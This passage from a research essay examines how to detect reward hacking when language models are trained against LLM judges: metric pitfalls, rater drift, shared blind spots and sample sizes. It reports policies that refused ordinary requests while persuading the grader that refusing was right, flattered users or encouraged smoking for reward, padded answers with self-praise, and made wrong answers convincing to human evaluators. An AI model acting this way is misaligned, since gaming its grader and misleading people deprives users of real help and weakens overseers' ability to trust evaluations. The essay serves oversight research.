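| GPT-5.4 | Panel member | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Panel member | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Panel member | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| All three panel members fail it | Used in the exploitation rate | 80.5 | 80.3 |

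The differences are small. GPT-4o-mini is about four points behind GPT-OSS-120B in medicine and six in science, yet the policies trained against these two judges had very different exploitation rates. GPT-OSS-120B also did slightly better than GPT-5.4, one of the models meant to check it. With only 100 prompts per domain, a difference of a point or less means little, but these results don't show that the panel was clearly more accurate than the strong judge.

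Mistakes by the experts could make the judges look more alike than they are. If the experts labeled 15% of criteria wrongly, at random, a judge that is wrong on 7% of criteria would agree with them 80% of the time, and a judge that is wrong on 14% would agree 75% of the time. The second judge makes twice as many mistakes, but its agreement with the experts is only five points lower.

Macro-F1 also doesn't show whether a grader's errors are mostly wrong passes or wrong fails, a distinction needed for monitoring. The two invented graders below each marked 100 criteria, of which an expert passed 50.

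| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 35 |
| Grader passes, expert fails | 15 | 5 |
| Grader fails, expert passes | 5 | 15 |
| Both fail | 35 | 45 |
| Macro-F1 | 80% | 80% |
| Grader's pass rate | 60% | 40% |
| Share of grader's fails that the expert passes | 12.5% | 25% |

Both graders match the expert equally well by this measure, but their scores for the same answers differ by 20 points.

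Mahmoud and colleagues argue that their macro-F1 figures support treating the exploitation rate as a conservative lower bound on the hacking that people would find. But if the panel resembles the strict grader, experts would accept a quarter of what it rejects, and some of the criteria counted as exploited would be deserved passes. To settle this, the researchers would have to report how often the experts agreed when all three panel members failed a criterion.

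The experts' labels are also for answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, older models that had never trained against these judges, and the prompts and rubrics came from a different source than those in the training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the test as evidence that the panel can grade rubrics in general. The test can't show whether the panel still agrees with people about answers from a policy trained for 400 steps to score well with GPT-4o-mini. A more direct test would have experts grade answers from late in the weak-judge runs, including some of the weak judge's passes that the panel rejected.

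Grading each medical criterion in a separate request changed agreement by less than 1.5 points, so the results don't depend much on whether the models grade a whole rubric at once. Claude Opus 4.6 has scores for about 200 fewer science criteria than GPT-4o-mini, or 6% of the total. If the missing criteria were unusually hard, their absence could explain part of its lead.

### Agreement depends on what the criterion asks

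According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel agrees with experts at a rate within the range that human raters reach with each other on the benchmarks HealthBench and *PRBench* (2025), the latter a large set of expert-curated criteria for questions in law and finance. If so, 80% may be about as high as a judge can score on criteria of this kind, and one expert's verdict is an unreliable reference.

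People agree much more often when criteria are concrete. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two investment bankers independently graded spreadsheets, presentations and other files that AI agents had produced for 24 banking tasks. They gave the same verdict on 92.1% of 2,464 criteria. More than a third of the criteria mainly concern things a person can look up, such as whether a figure matches its source, a required section exists or a tab has the right name.

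The bankers would often have agreed by luck, because most criteria were met. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

In the final labels, 66.3% of criteria are met. Two raters who each passed that share at random would agree on about 55% of criteria. With observed agreement of 92.1%, kappa is (0.921 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or about 0.82, which matches the value the study reports.

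If each banker passed about two-thirds of the criteria, these figures imply a macro-F1 of about 91% between the two bankers. As a rough comparison, the best models scored about 80% against the medical and science experts. The bankers' F1 on unmet criteria alone would be about 0.88. A judge that could open the files and run its own checks on them reached 0.864 against the final labels, nearly as good as a second banker. This comparison slightly favors the judge because a senior reviewer had already corrected those labels.

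Criteria that call for an opinion are harder to grade consistently. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared how several judge models graded research plans. Kappa between judges was below 0.35 on whether a plan had a well-justified rationale and on whether it had no overlooked flaws. The judges were models, but there is little reason to expect people to find such questions easy. A monitor that pools all criteria could therefore flag ordinary differences of opinion on the vague ones as reward hacking.

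Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everything passes. In the same study, judges agreed more than 90% of the time that a plan had no ethical issues, but kappa was below 0.25, mainly because most plans were ethically sound. Two raters who each pass 95% of plans would agree on 90.5% of them by chance, so if they actually agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.16.

This is a problem for anyone who tracks kappa during training, because pass rates rise as the policy improves. Suppose two raters each make random mistakes on 5% of criteria. They agree on 90.5% of verdicts whatever the pass rate, but kappa is 0.81 when the policy meets half its criteria and 0.45 when it meets 95% of them. Kappa falls even though the raters are as accurate as before and the policy is much better. Counting over-credits and under-credits separately, as before, avoids this false alarm.

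### People's ratings of answers from training

A judge's agreement with human raters on ordinary answers is reassuring only if it also holds for answers from policies trained with that judge. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three simulated settings and had people rate answers the models produced during training. Two settings involved advice about risky behavior, such as whether to start smoking, and the third involved political questions. The training judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predicted how satisfied a simulated user would be. Half of the users wanted encouragement or agreement, so the policies could score higher by flattering them.

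A separate judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored how strongly each answer encouraged the harmful behavior or echoed the user's politics. To check this judge, the three researchers themselves rated 150 answers, 50 from each setting. They didn't know which model had written an answer, which training step it came from, or how the judge had scored it. Answers from the last third of training were three times as likely to be sampled.

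The researchers averaged two of the three people's ratings, then compared the third person and the judge each with that average. They repeated this with each person as the third. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Setting | Alpha, held-out person | Alpha, judge | Average rating, people | Average rating, judge |
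|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-coach chatbot | 0.723 | 0.680 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| General advice | 0.796 | 0.640 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Political questions | 0.767 | 0.844 | nearly equal | nearly equal |
| All together | 0.807 | 0.786 | | |

The judge did noticeably worse than people on general advice, although the overall figures make it look almost as good as a person. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that pooling the settings raises alpha by widening the spread of scores, regardless of how good the raters are. They also caution that 50 answers per setting are too few to draw strong conclusions from the separate values.

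In both advice settings, the judge rated the answers as less harmful than people did, but ranked them in much the same order. Its average rank correlation with people was 0.831, compared with 0.822 for a held-out person. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore argue that the judge can track changes during training even though its absolute scores are too low. Their main measure is the difference in scores between answers to flattery-seeking users and answers to other users, so a constant error would cancel out.

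But the error may not be constant. The scale runs from 1 to 5, where 1 means no harm. On life-coach answers, people's average rating was 1.1 points above this minimum and the judge's was 0.7. On general advice, the averages were 2.3 and 1.5 points above it. In both cases the judge's figure was about 65% of people's. Two averages can't establish that the error is proportional, but a proportional error fits them better than a constant one. A proportional error wouldn't cancel out, and a monitor relying on the judge would understate any increase in harm by about a third.

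The results also combine answers from all stages of training. Testing whether the judge becomes less reliable as training goes on would require comparing its error on early answers with its error on late ones. With 150 answers spread across 11 models and three settings, that comparison would be very rough. Eshuijs and colleagues checked the training judge only against another language model, not against human raters, and the two models agreed poorly.

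### Raters who change their standards

People may change their standard between rounds, whereas a stronger model with fixed settings applies much the same one each time. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) reports this kind of change as "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria seem to depend on the particular outputs a person has seen.

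Giving raters a written rubric limits how much their standards change over time but can't eliminate the change. For example, on the criterion about explaining how to test for overwatering, a rater might at first accept "check the soil regularly". After reading forty answers that say only this, the same rater may decide that an explanation has to include what to check for. If this happens between rating rounds, human scores fall while the judge's stay up, just as they would if the policy had learned to exploit the judge.

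The raters can separate the two by regrading a fixed set of old answers in every round. In this invented example, the fixed set is the answers from round 1.

| | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, new answers | 70% | 80% |
| People's pass rate, new answers | 60% | 58% |
| People's pass rate, fixed set | 60% | 52% |

People have become stricter, as the last row shows. They now pass only 52% of criteria on answers where they used to pass 60%. By their current standard, the policy has improved from 52% to 58%. The judge's score rose by 10 points, so the gap between the judge and people grew by 4 points. Without the last row, the policy would appear to have got slightly worse and the gap to have grown by 12 points.

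This correction assumes that raters have become equally stricter about old and new answers. The forty vague answers might have made them stricter mainly about vague answers, which are more common late in training. The fixed set should therefore include answers from several checkpoints, with a few added as training goes on. If the raters' new standard is better, the researchers should have the old answers graded again before drawing a trend line through all the rounds.

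Raters may also remember answers they have already graded and repeat their earlier verdicts to stay consistent, which would hide drift. Assigning each repeated answer to a different rater helps, as long as every rater grades both old and new answers in each round.

### Running a rating round

A sound rating round starts by mixing answers from the new checkpoint with answers from earlier ones in random order. If raters grade all the early answers in one week and all the late ones in the next, fatigue or a change of mood can look like a change in the policy. Step numbers and judge verdicts are easy to remove, as Eshuijs and colleagues showed, but raters may still recognize the late answers. These are often much longer, and a rater who expects long answers to be hacked may grade them more harshly. Including equally long answers from another model would make length a less reliable clue.

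The three raters in Eshuijs and colleagues' study were also its authors. They couldn't see the judge's scores, but they knew what the study was about and had written the definitions they were applying. Outside raters are more likely to reveal that a criterion is ambiguous or means something different to other people.

At least two people should grade some of the criteria independently, because a single set of verdicts doesn't show how often raters disagree. Dücker and colleagues had two bankers grade every criterion, and a senior reviewer then resolved their roughly 195 disagreements. The reviewer could also correct verdicts the bankers agreed on, which helps when both make the same mistake. Half of the agents' work came from each of two models, so that the labels wouldn't depend on only one model's typical mistakes.

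When the budget is too small to review everything, reviewers should choose cases at random or by whether the human raters disagree with each other, and should not know how the judge ruled. Rechecking only the suspected exploits, where a person rejects something that the judge passed, corrects mistakes in one direction only. Suppose a rater wrongly fails 5 criteria in 100 and wrongly passes 5 others, and the judge passed all ten. Rechecking the rejected passes corrects the first five but not the other five, so the human score rises by 5 points and the gap between the human and judge scores shrinks by the same amount.

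Adjudicators will also find criteria on which careful raters keep disagreeing. Writing down a ruling for each of these criteria and applying it to all the answers, including earlier ones, is better than settling each case separately. If the adjudicator can't decide either, the criterion is probably too vague to provide evidence for or against exploitation, and analysts should report it separately.

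Llama 2's team found an inexpensive way to repeat such comparisons without a separate study. When annotators compared answers to produce the next batch of training data, some answers came from the new model and some from the previous version, so the labels also compared the two versions on new prompts. A team that trains on a rubric could do something similar whenever it collects human labels to improve its judge, as long as it sets some labels aside for monitoring.

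Each of these studies supplies part of the evidence for human monitoring, but none had people grade the same criteria at successive checkpoints. Meta's annotators worked in repeated rounds but compared whole answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' experts graded individual criteria, but on answers by other models. Eshuijs and colleagues rated answers from training, but in a single pooled round and on one graded scale per setting.

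### What people notice when they read

Reading answers can reveal a problem that no criterion covers. The Llama 2 team noticed from reading outputs that the third version of its chat model was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines, although the model had kept improving overall. Each version had learned only from the previous version's answers, so the team began to include the best answers from all earlier versions. It reports a considerable improvement but gives no figures. The decline in rhyming looks more like forgetting than reward hacking, and a set of medical or scientific rubrics would not detect it.

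Mahmoud and colleagues cite more direct evidence of exploitation from *AdvancedIF*, a study of instruction following. Models trained on rubrics produced odd artifacts and long evaluations of their own work that fooled the judge, and the researchers proposed adding criteria against this behavior. Self-praise was also one of the features that Wang and colleagues planted in their judge, which suggests that their experiment was less artificial than it may seem. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* for the concern that gains under a policy's own grading may not carry over to stronger evaluators.

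After rating the 150 answers, Eshuijs and colleagues looked at those where the training reward differed most from the harm score. Many of those with low rewards hedged, refused or referred the user to a professional. In the advice settings, many with high rewards asked the user questions. The researchers then wrote rules to detect these and several other features in 15,636 answers, and used regression to estimate how much of the variation in reward the features explained.

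| Setting | Harm score alone | Harm score and text features |
|---|---|---|
| Political questions | 65% | 70% |
| General advice | 29% | 48% |
| Life-coach chatbot | 5% | 24% |

On political questions, the reward depended mostly on how closely the answer matched the user's views. In the other two settings, it depended more on other features, some of them harmless. A policy could raise its reward either by asking a thoughtful question or by encouraging someone to smoke, so a rising reward in these settings would be weak evidence of harm. The regression covers only answers that these policies wrote, and other features could matter as much in answers they didn't write.

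On political questions, answers containing words such as "however" tended to get higher rewards. The researchers had expected lower rewards, because these users wanted agreement and such words usually introduce the other side. But many of the answers stated the opposing view first, then used "however" to explain why the user was right, which may explain the higher rewards.

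## When the judge and the reference rater are both wrong, or the rubric is

If an answer fools both the judge and the reference rater, their verdicts agree and the monitor records the hack as improvement. The same happens when an answer exploits a gap in the rubric, however careful the raters are.

### A reference model with the judge's blind spots

Suppose that, before training, the judge wrongly passes 10% of all criteria, and the reference rater makes the same mistake on half of these. The measured over-credit share is then 5%. By the end of training, the judge wrongly passes 30%. If the reference rater still misses half the errors, the measured share rises to 15%, which understates the problem but shows the right trend. But if the policy has drifted toward answers that fool both raters, and the reference rater now misses nine errors in ten, the measured share falls to 3%.

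Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case much like this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores and used them as training judges. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. The others, called reasoning judges, were first trained to imitate the reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B wrote before each score, then trained with reinforcement learning to predict the score. The judges supplied rewards to three small policies for up to 1,200 steps, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts.

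When the training judge scored without reasoning first, its scores rose almost to the maximum while GPT-OSS-120B's eventually fell. Using a larger judge of this kind only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both sets of scores kept rising. GPT-OSS-120B's rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster.

The researchers then read more than 100 answers by one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it consistently declined ordinary requests and added text that persuaded the grader that declining was correct. They rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times to warn against this trick, but this didn't help.

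The table compares how well each judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers (Krippendorff's alpha) with what happened during policy training.

| Training judge | Agreement | Scores from judge and GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 0.878 | Diverged |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, given a rubric | 0.897 | Diverged |
| 4 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.851 | Diverged |
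| 4 billion, reasoning, imitation first | 0.859 | Both rose |
| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Diverged |
| 8 billion, reasoning, imitation first | 0.893 | Both rose |

Agreement hardly distinguishes the two outcomes. The judge in the last row and the other 4-billion-parameter judge whose scores rose had both been trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. They probably picked up some of its weaknesses too, so a policy that learned to fool the judge could also fool the reference. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. Still, developers who train a smaller judge to imitate a stronger model would do well to choose a different model as the reference.

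The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so these results don't show whether the trick would work on another company's model.

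The 14-billion-parameter judge with a rubric used it only to guide one overall score. Grading each criterion separately would probably block this trick, since an answer that declines to help is unlikely to explain how to test for overwatering. We don't know whether a policy could find a subtler trick that works on separate verdicts. A sudden rise in both raters' scores is a good reason to read some answers, and here a handful would have been enough to reveal the trick.

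### What a second model family adds

Using a reference panel from several companies may not solve the problem, because its members may still make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common label.

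If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, three judges are worth 1.7 votes, and no number of similar judges can exceed 2.6. On the 319 pairs where all nine gave the same label, they were wrong 9% of the time.

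These figures may not carry over to rubrics. Kohli chose to include many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, and no policy had been trained against the judges. But the correlations between individual judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and two judges with a correlation of 0.16 are worth 1.7 votes, as many as an average panel of three. Developers could therefore choose a reference rater by having people grade a sample of criteria before training and picking the model whose errors overlap least with the training judge's.

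Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of models from three companies, but they acknowledge that it might share errors with the training judges. The panel's members seemed to agree with one another more closely than with the experts. Although these two comparisons used different answers and measures, they leave open the possibility that all three models share errors. The exploitation rate is especially likely to miss shared errors because it excludes a pass if a trick fools even one member. Analysts looking for these errors should therefore also read passes that only one member rejects.

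Another option is to give the reference rater information the judge lacks. *JuryProbe* (2026) examines panels that judge factual claims without sources, whose members can therefore all accept the same false claim. It evaluates a system that checks risky acceptances against evidence. For a criterion about a drug dose, looking up the dose is likely to help more than asking another model to recall it.

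Each time developers keep the checkpoint or training method that the reference rater prefers, they also weakly select for answers that fool it. A second reference rater not used in these choices would give a fairer final assessment.

### When people are misled

A policy can also learn to write wrong answers that people accept, which matters because people are the natural check on a panel of models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human ratings. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs.

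The question-answering experiments used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming experiments, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, which stood in for the simple tests people tend to write. Evaluators then graded outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

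| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so training mainly made wrong outputs more convincing. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But even before training, they did little better on the questions than guessing, which would be wrong half the time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes.

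In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found serious problems. The training setup cut the passages so short that the policy couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models weren't given the passages at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

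Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with roughly 50% after training in the original experiment. They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, but their control run casts doubt on this. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so they no longer counted it as hacking. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore have made some difference. A rising reward with flat accuracy could also still be hacking by Wang and colleagues' definition.

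They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although the setup also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. The original ratings are therefore still evidence that a policy trained this way can mislead people, but weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. Rubric training can have a similar flaw. A judge that grades medical claims from memory can't always tell a true claim from a plausible one, so a policy that doesn't know the answer either can still earn credit by sounding right.

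Giving experts more time and better tools should help, though Wen and colleagues didn't vary time or skill. The correct answers in the passage dataset come from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which suggests that careful readers can settle most of the questions. But those readers weren't shown a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

Evaluators in the programming task could run the code and write their own tests, but this did not guarantee correct ratings. In a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, usually simple ones, while the benchmark had about 34 per problem. The policy had learned to pass simple tests, so the evaluators were repeating much the same check that had produced the reward. A full set of difficult tests would have helped them more than extra time, just as a reliable medical reference would help a rater checking doses.

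To measure whether its raters are being misled, a monitoring team could have experts slowly check a small sample of answers from early and late in training, using sources, and compare their verdicts with the regular raters' verdicts. If the regular raters approve a growing share of the criteria that the experts find unmet, the raters' agreement with the judge is no longer reassuring.

### A rubric that leaves things out

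To look for rubric-gap hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from their strong-judge medical run with the untrained one on 500 prompts. The three panel models first graded the answers with the rubric, then rated them without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

The two methods often favored different policies on the same prompt. Both had a clear winner by majority vote on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the rubric favored the trained policy, while the rubric-free ratings favored the untrained one. The reverse happened on only 8.

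For the rubric-free ratings, each model saw the two answers in both orders and scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table gives the average change from the untrained to the trained policy, and the results of the same comparison on HealthBench.

| Quality | Change, main medical prompts | Change, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
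| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the balance of the rubrics caused this. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for including something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which penalize errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. During training, the pass rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on presence-based criteria and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on absence-based ones. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which a policy can meet by adding a standard warning.

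Such a rubric could reward a worse answer. Criteria that require the judge to verify correctness carried only 3.6% of the weight. Suppose a rubric has one such criterion with that weight, and a policy adds a paragraph that states a required fact worth 5% but also contains an error. Its reward still rises by 1.4 points. Further errors don't lower the reward, because the criterion has already failed. The untrained policy failed criteria of this kind almost two-thirds of the time, so many of its answers could have included more errors without losing any reward.

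However, the evidence for this explanation is correlational. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and meeting more criteria was correlated with making more false claims for presence-based criteria but not for absence-based ones. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to presence-based criteria, so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

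The HealthBench results don't settle this either. HealthBench rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence-based criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller changes on HealthBench consistent with that better balance. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the rubric-free judges didn't see them, so the rubrics can't explain why the rubric-free ratings fell less. A likelier reason is that the answers were shorter, averaging only 3,444 characters after training. A proper test would train two policies on the same prompts and give absence-based criteria more weight in the rubrics for one of them.

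The rubric-free judges had their own biases. Their instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On their scale, an answer with one or two false claims received a 5 for factual correctness, and one with three or four received a 3. An answer with 30 claims, three of them false, would score lower than one with 10 claims and a single error, although both are wrong 10% of the time. Padding also lowered their scores for conciseness and relevance. Some patients might prefer the longer answer, and the comparison included no human raters.

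Even so, the instructions are unlikely to explain the whole decline. All three models preferred the untrained policy overall, and replacing the weak training judge with the strong one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

A holistic rating, one score for the whole answer, is therefore a useful addition to the criterion ratings. It can't replace them, because it also fell in the weak-judge runs, so a drop alone doesn't show whether the judge or the rubric is at fault. If the holistic rating falls while the judge and the reference rater still agree on the criteria, the rubric is more likely at fault, unless both raters are missing the same problem.

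Developers could reduce the effect of the raters' own preferences by running the comparison with and without instructions about length, and by having people rate some of the same pairs. They should also keep the holistic score out of the reward, or the policy will learn to exploit it too. When that score drops, reading the answers can show which criteria to add. For factual errors, a penalty for each false claim would work better than a single pass or fail, provided the judge can check the claims.

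## How many ratings it takes to see a divergence

A team with an accurate reference rater and a complete rubric can still miss exploitation if it rates too few answers. Suppose the rater rejects 3 of 30 answers the judge passed at one checkpoint and 6 of 30 at the next. The rejected-pass rate has doubled, but a difference this large turns up by chance in more than a quarter of such comparisons.

### Comparing two checkpoints

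Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true rejected-pass rates at two checkpoints. The number of rated passes needed at each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on the chosen risk of error. For a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. The square of their sum is 7.85. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same approximation.

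If the rate rises from 10% to 20%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the denominator is 0.01, so the team needs 7.85 × 25, or about 196 rated passes per checkpoint. A rise half that size, from 10% to 15%, takes about 683, three and a half times as many. With either sample size, the team would still miss one in five real rises of the corresponding size.

Rating only the judge's passes saves effort because a criterion the judge failed can't be an undeserved pass. If the judge passes half of all criteria, a rise in the rejected-pass rate from 10% to 20% raises the over-credit share from 5% to 10%. Detecting that rise in a sample of all verdicts would take about 432 verdicts per checkpoint. The saving shrinks as the judge passes more criteria. At a pass rate of 88%, detecting the same rise in the rejected-pass rate would take about 228 verdicts sampled from all of them.

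However, ratings of only the judge's passes don't reveal under-credit, so the analyst can't calculate the judge–reference gap or tell whether the answers are improving. There may be little under-credit to miss when a judge's errors are as one-sided as those described earlier, but the analyst still needs the reference score to decide whether to stop training. Human raters who see only passes will also soon realize how the judge ruled. Adding some of the judge's fails, perhaps one for every four passes, keeps raters from assuming the judge passed every answer and gives a rough estimate of under-credit.

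### Testing many criteria

Suppose the team tests 20 criteria that appear in every rubric. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so the team tests each criterion at the 0.25% level. This raises $z_{\alpha/2}$ from 1.96 to 3.02 and the required number of passes from 196 to about 374 per criterion. If the team applies the stricter threshold but still rates only 196 passes per criterion, it will detect a real doubling 41% of the time.

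*evalci* also offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method applies the Bonferroni threshold to the strongest result and slightly easier thresholds to the rest, with the same protection against false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the criteria it flags, which is probably enough when a flag only prompts somebody to read the disputed passes.

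Pooling all 20 criteria avoids the correction, but it can hide a rise in a single criterion. If one criterion goes from 10% to 20% and the other 19 stay at 10%, the pooled rate rises only to 10.5%, and detecting that takes about 58,000 rated passes per checkpoint. Testing the criteria separately takes 20 × 374, or about 7,500. If all 20 rise together, the pooled test needs only 196 in total. It makes sense to run both and reserve part of the permitted 5% for the pooled test.

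Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same dilution in a simulated monitoring system, where a cheap judge scored every answer and a stronger one scored a sample. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the answers. Tracking each topic separately made the decline detectable with the same sampling.

### Errors by the reference rater

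Mistakes by the reference rater make the measured change smaller. If the rater catches 90% of undeserved passes and wrongly rejects 10% of deserved ones, it rejects 18% of all passes when the true rate of undeserved passes is 10% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%), and 26% when the true rate is 20%. The measured rise is 8 points instead of 10, and chance variation is larger because the rates are closer to 50%. The team therefore needs about 417 passes per checkpoint instead of 196.

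Overall agreement is a poor guide to how much harm a rater's mistakes will do. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), model raters checked sentence pairs from a grammar benchmark in which about 5.5% of pairs were faulty. They agreed with the majority of human judges about 94% to 95% of the time but caught only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, compared with 47% for a single person.

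A rater that catches 20% of faulty items and wrongly rejects 2% of sound ones would reach 93.7% agreement on such a benchmark, compared with only 90% for the rater above. Yet it would need about 2,170 passes per checkpoint to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, five times as many as the other rater. A team should therefore measure how many known undeserved passes a model catches before relying on it as the reference.

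Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that can restore the size of the change. Here the analyst subtracts 10 points from each observed rate and divides by 0.8, which turns 18% and 26% back into 10% and 20%. The correction doesn't reduce the number of ratings needed, because the division magnifies the noise by the same factor as the change.

The correction also requires estimates of the rater's error rates, which come from a limited number of expert labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and passes 30% of answers. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, it takes about 200 expert labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points.

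Comparing two checkpoints is easier than estimating one rate, provided the rater's error rates are the same at both. Suppose experts label 100 deserved and 100 undeserved passes to measure the 90% rater's errors. With so few labels, the correction adds about ±6 points of uncertainty to a corrected rate of 20%, but only about ±1 point to a corrected rise of 10 points, because most of the error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

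Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of bad answers changes, as it would during training. Several alternatives work only if experts label new answers each time. But the correction assumes that the judge is as accurate on the new answers as on the ones experts labeled, and a policy that learns to write more convincing answers breaks that assumption. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the judge's slope was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for another. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates moved the difference between them further from the true value.

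Collecting more ratings can't fix this problem and may make it worse. Suppose every pass the judge gives is correct at both checkpoints, but the reference model wrongly rejects 2% of passes on short early answers and 5% on long late ones. With about 585 ratings per checkpoint, a standard test will find a significant rise in rejections four times out of five. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, likewise found too many false positives in tests on uncorrected judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. The expert check on early and late answers, suggested earlier for human raters, would also reveal a change in the reference model's error rate.

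### Several verdicts on one answer

The calculations so far treat every verdict as independent, but verdicts on the same answer tend to go together. A vague answer may earn several undeserved passes, and a rater who reads it generously may accept them all. If $m$ is the number of rated passes per answer and $\rho$ is the correlation between their verdicts, the required number of ratings grows by the design effect,

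$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 10 passes per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 196 ratings needed rise to about 549, or ten on each of 55 answers. Rating one pass on each of 196 answers would give the same precision with far fewer ratings, but raters would have to read more answers. At this correlation, the ratings on one answer are never worth more than five independent ratings, however long the rubric is.

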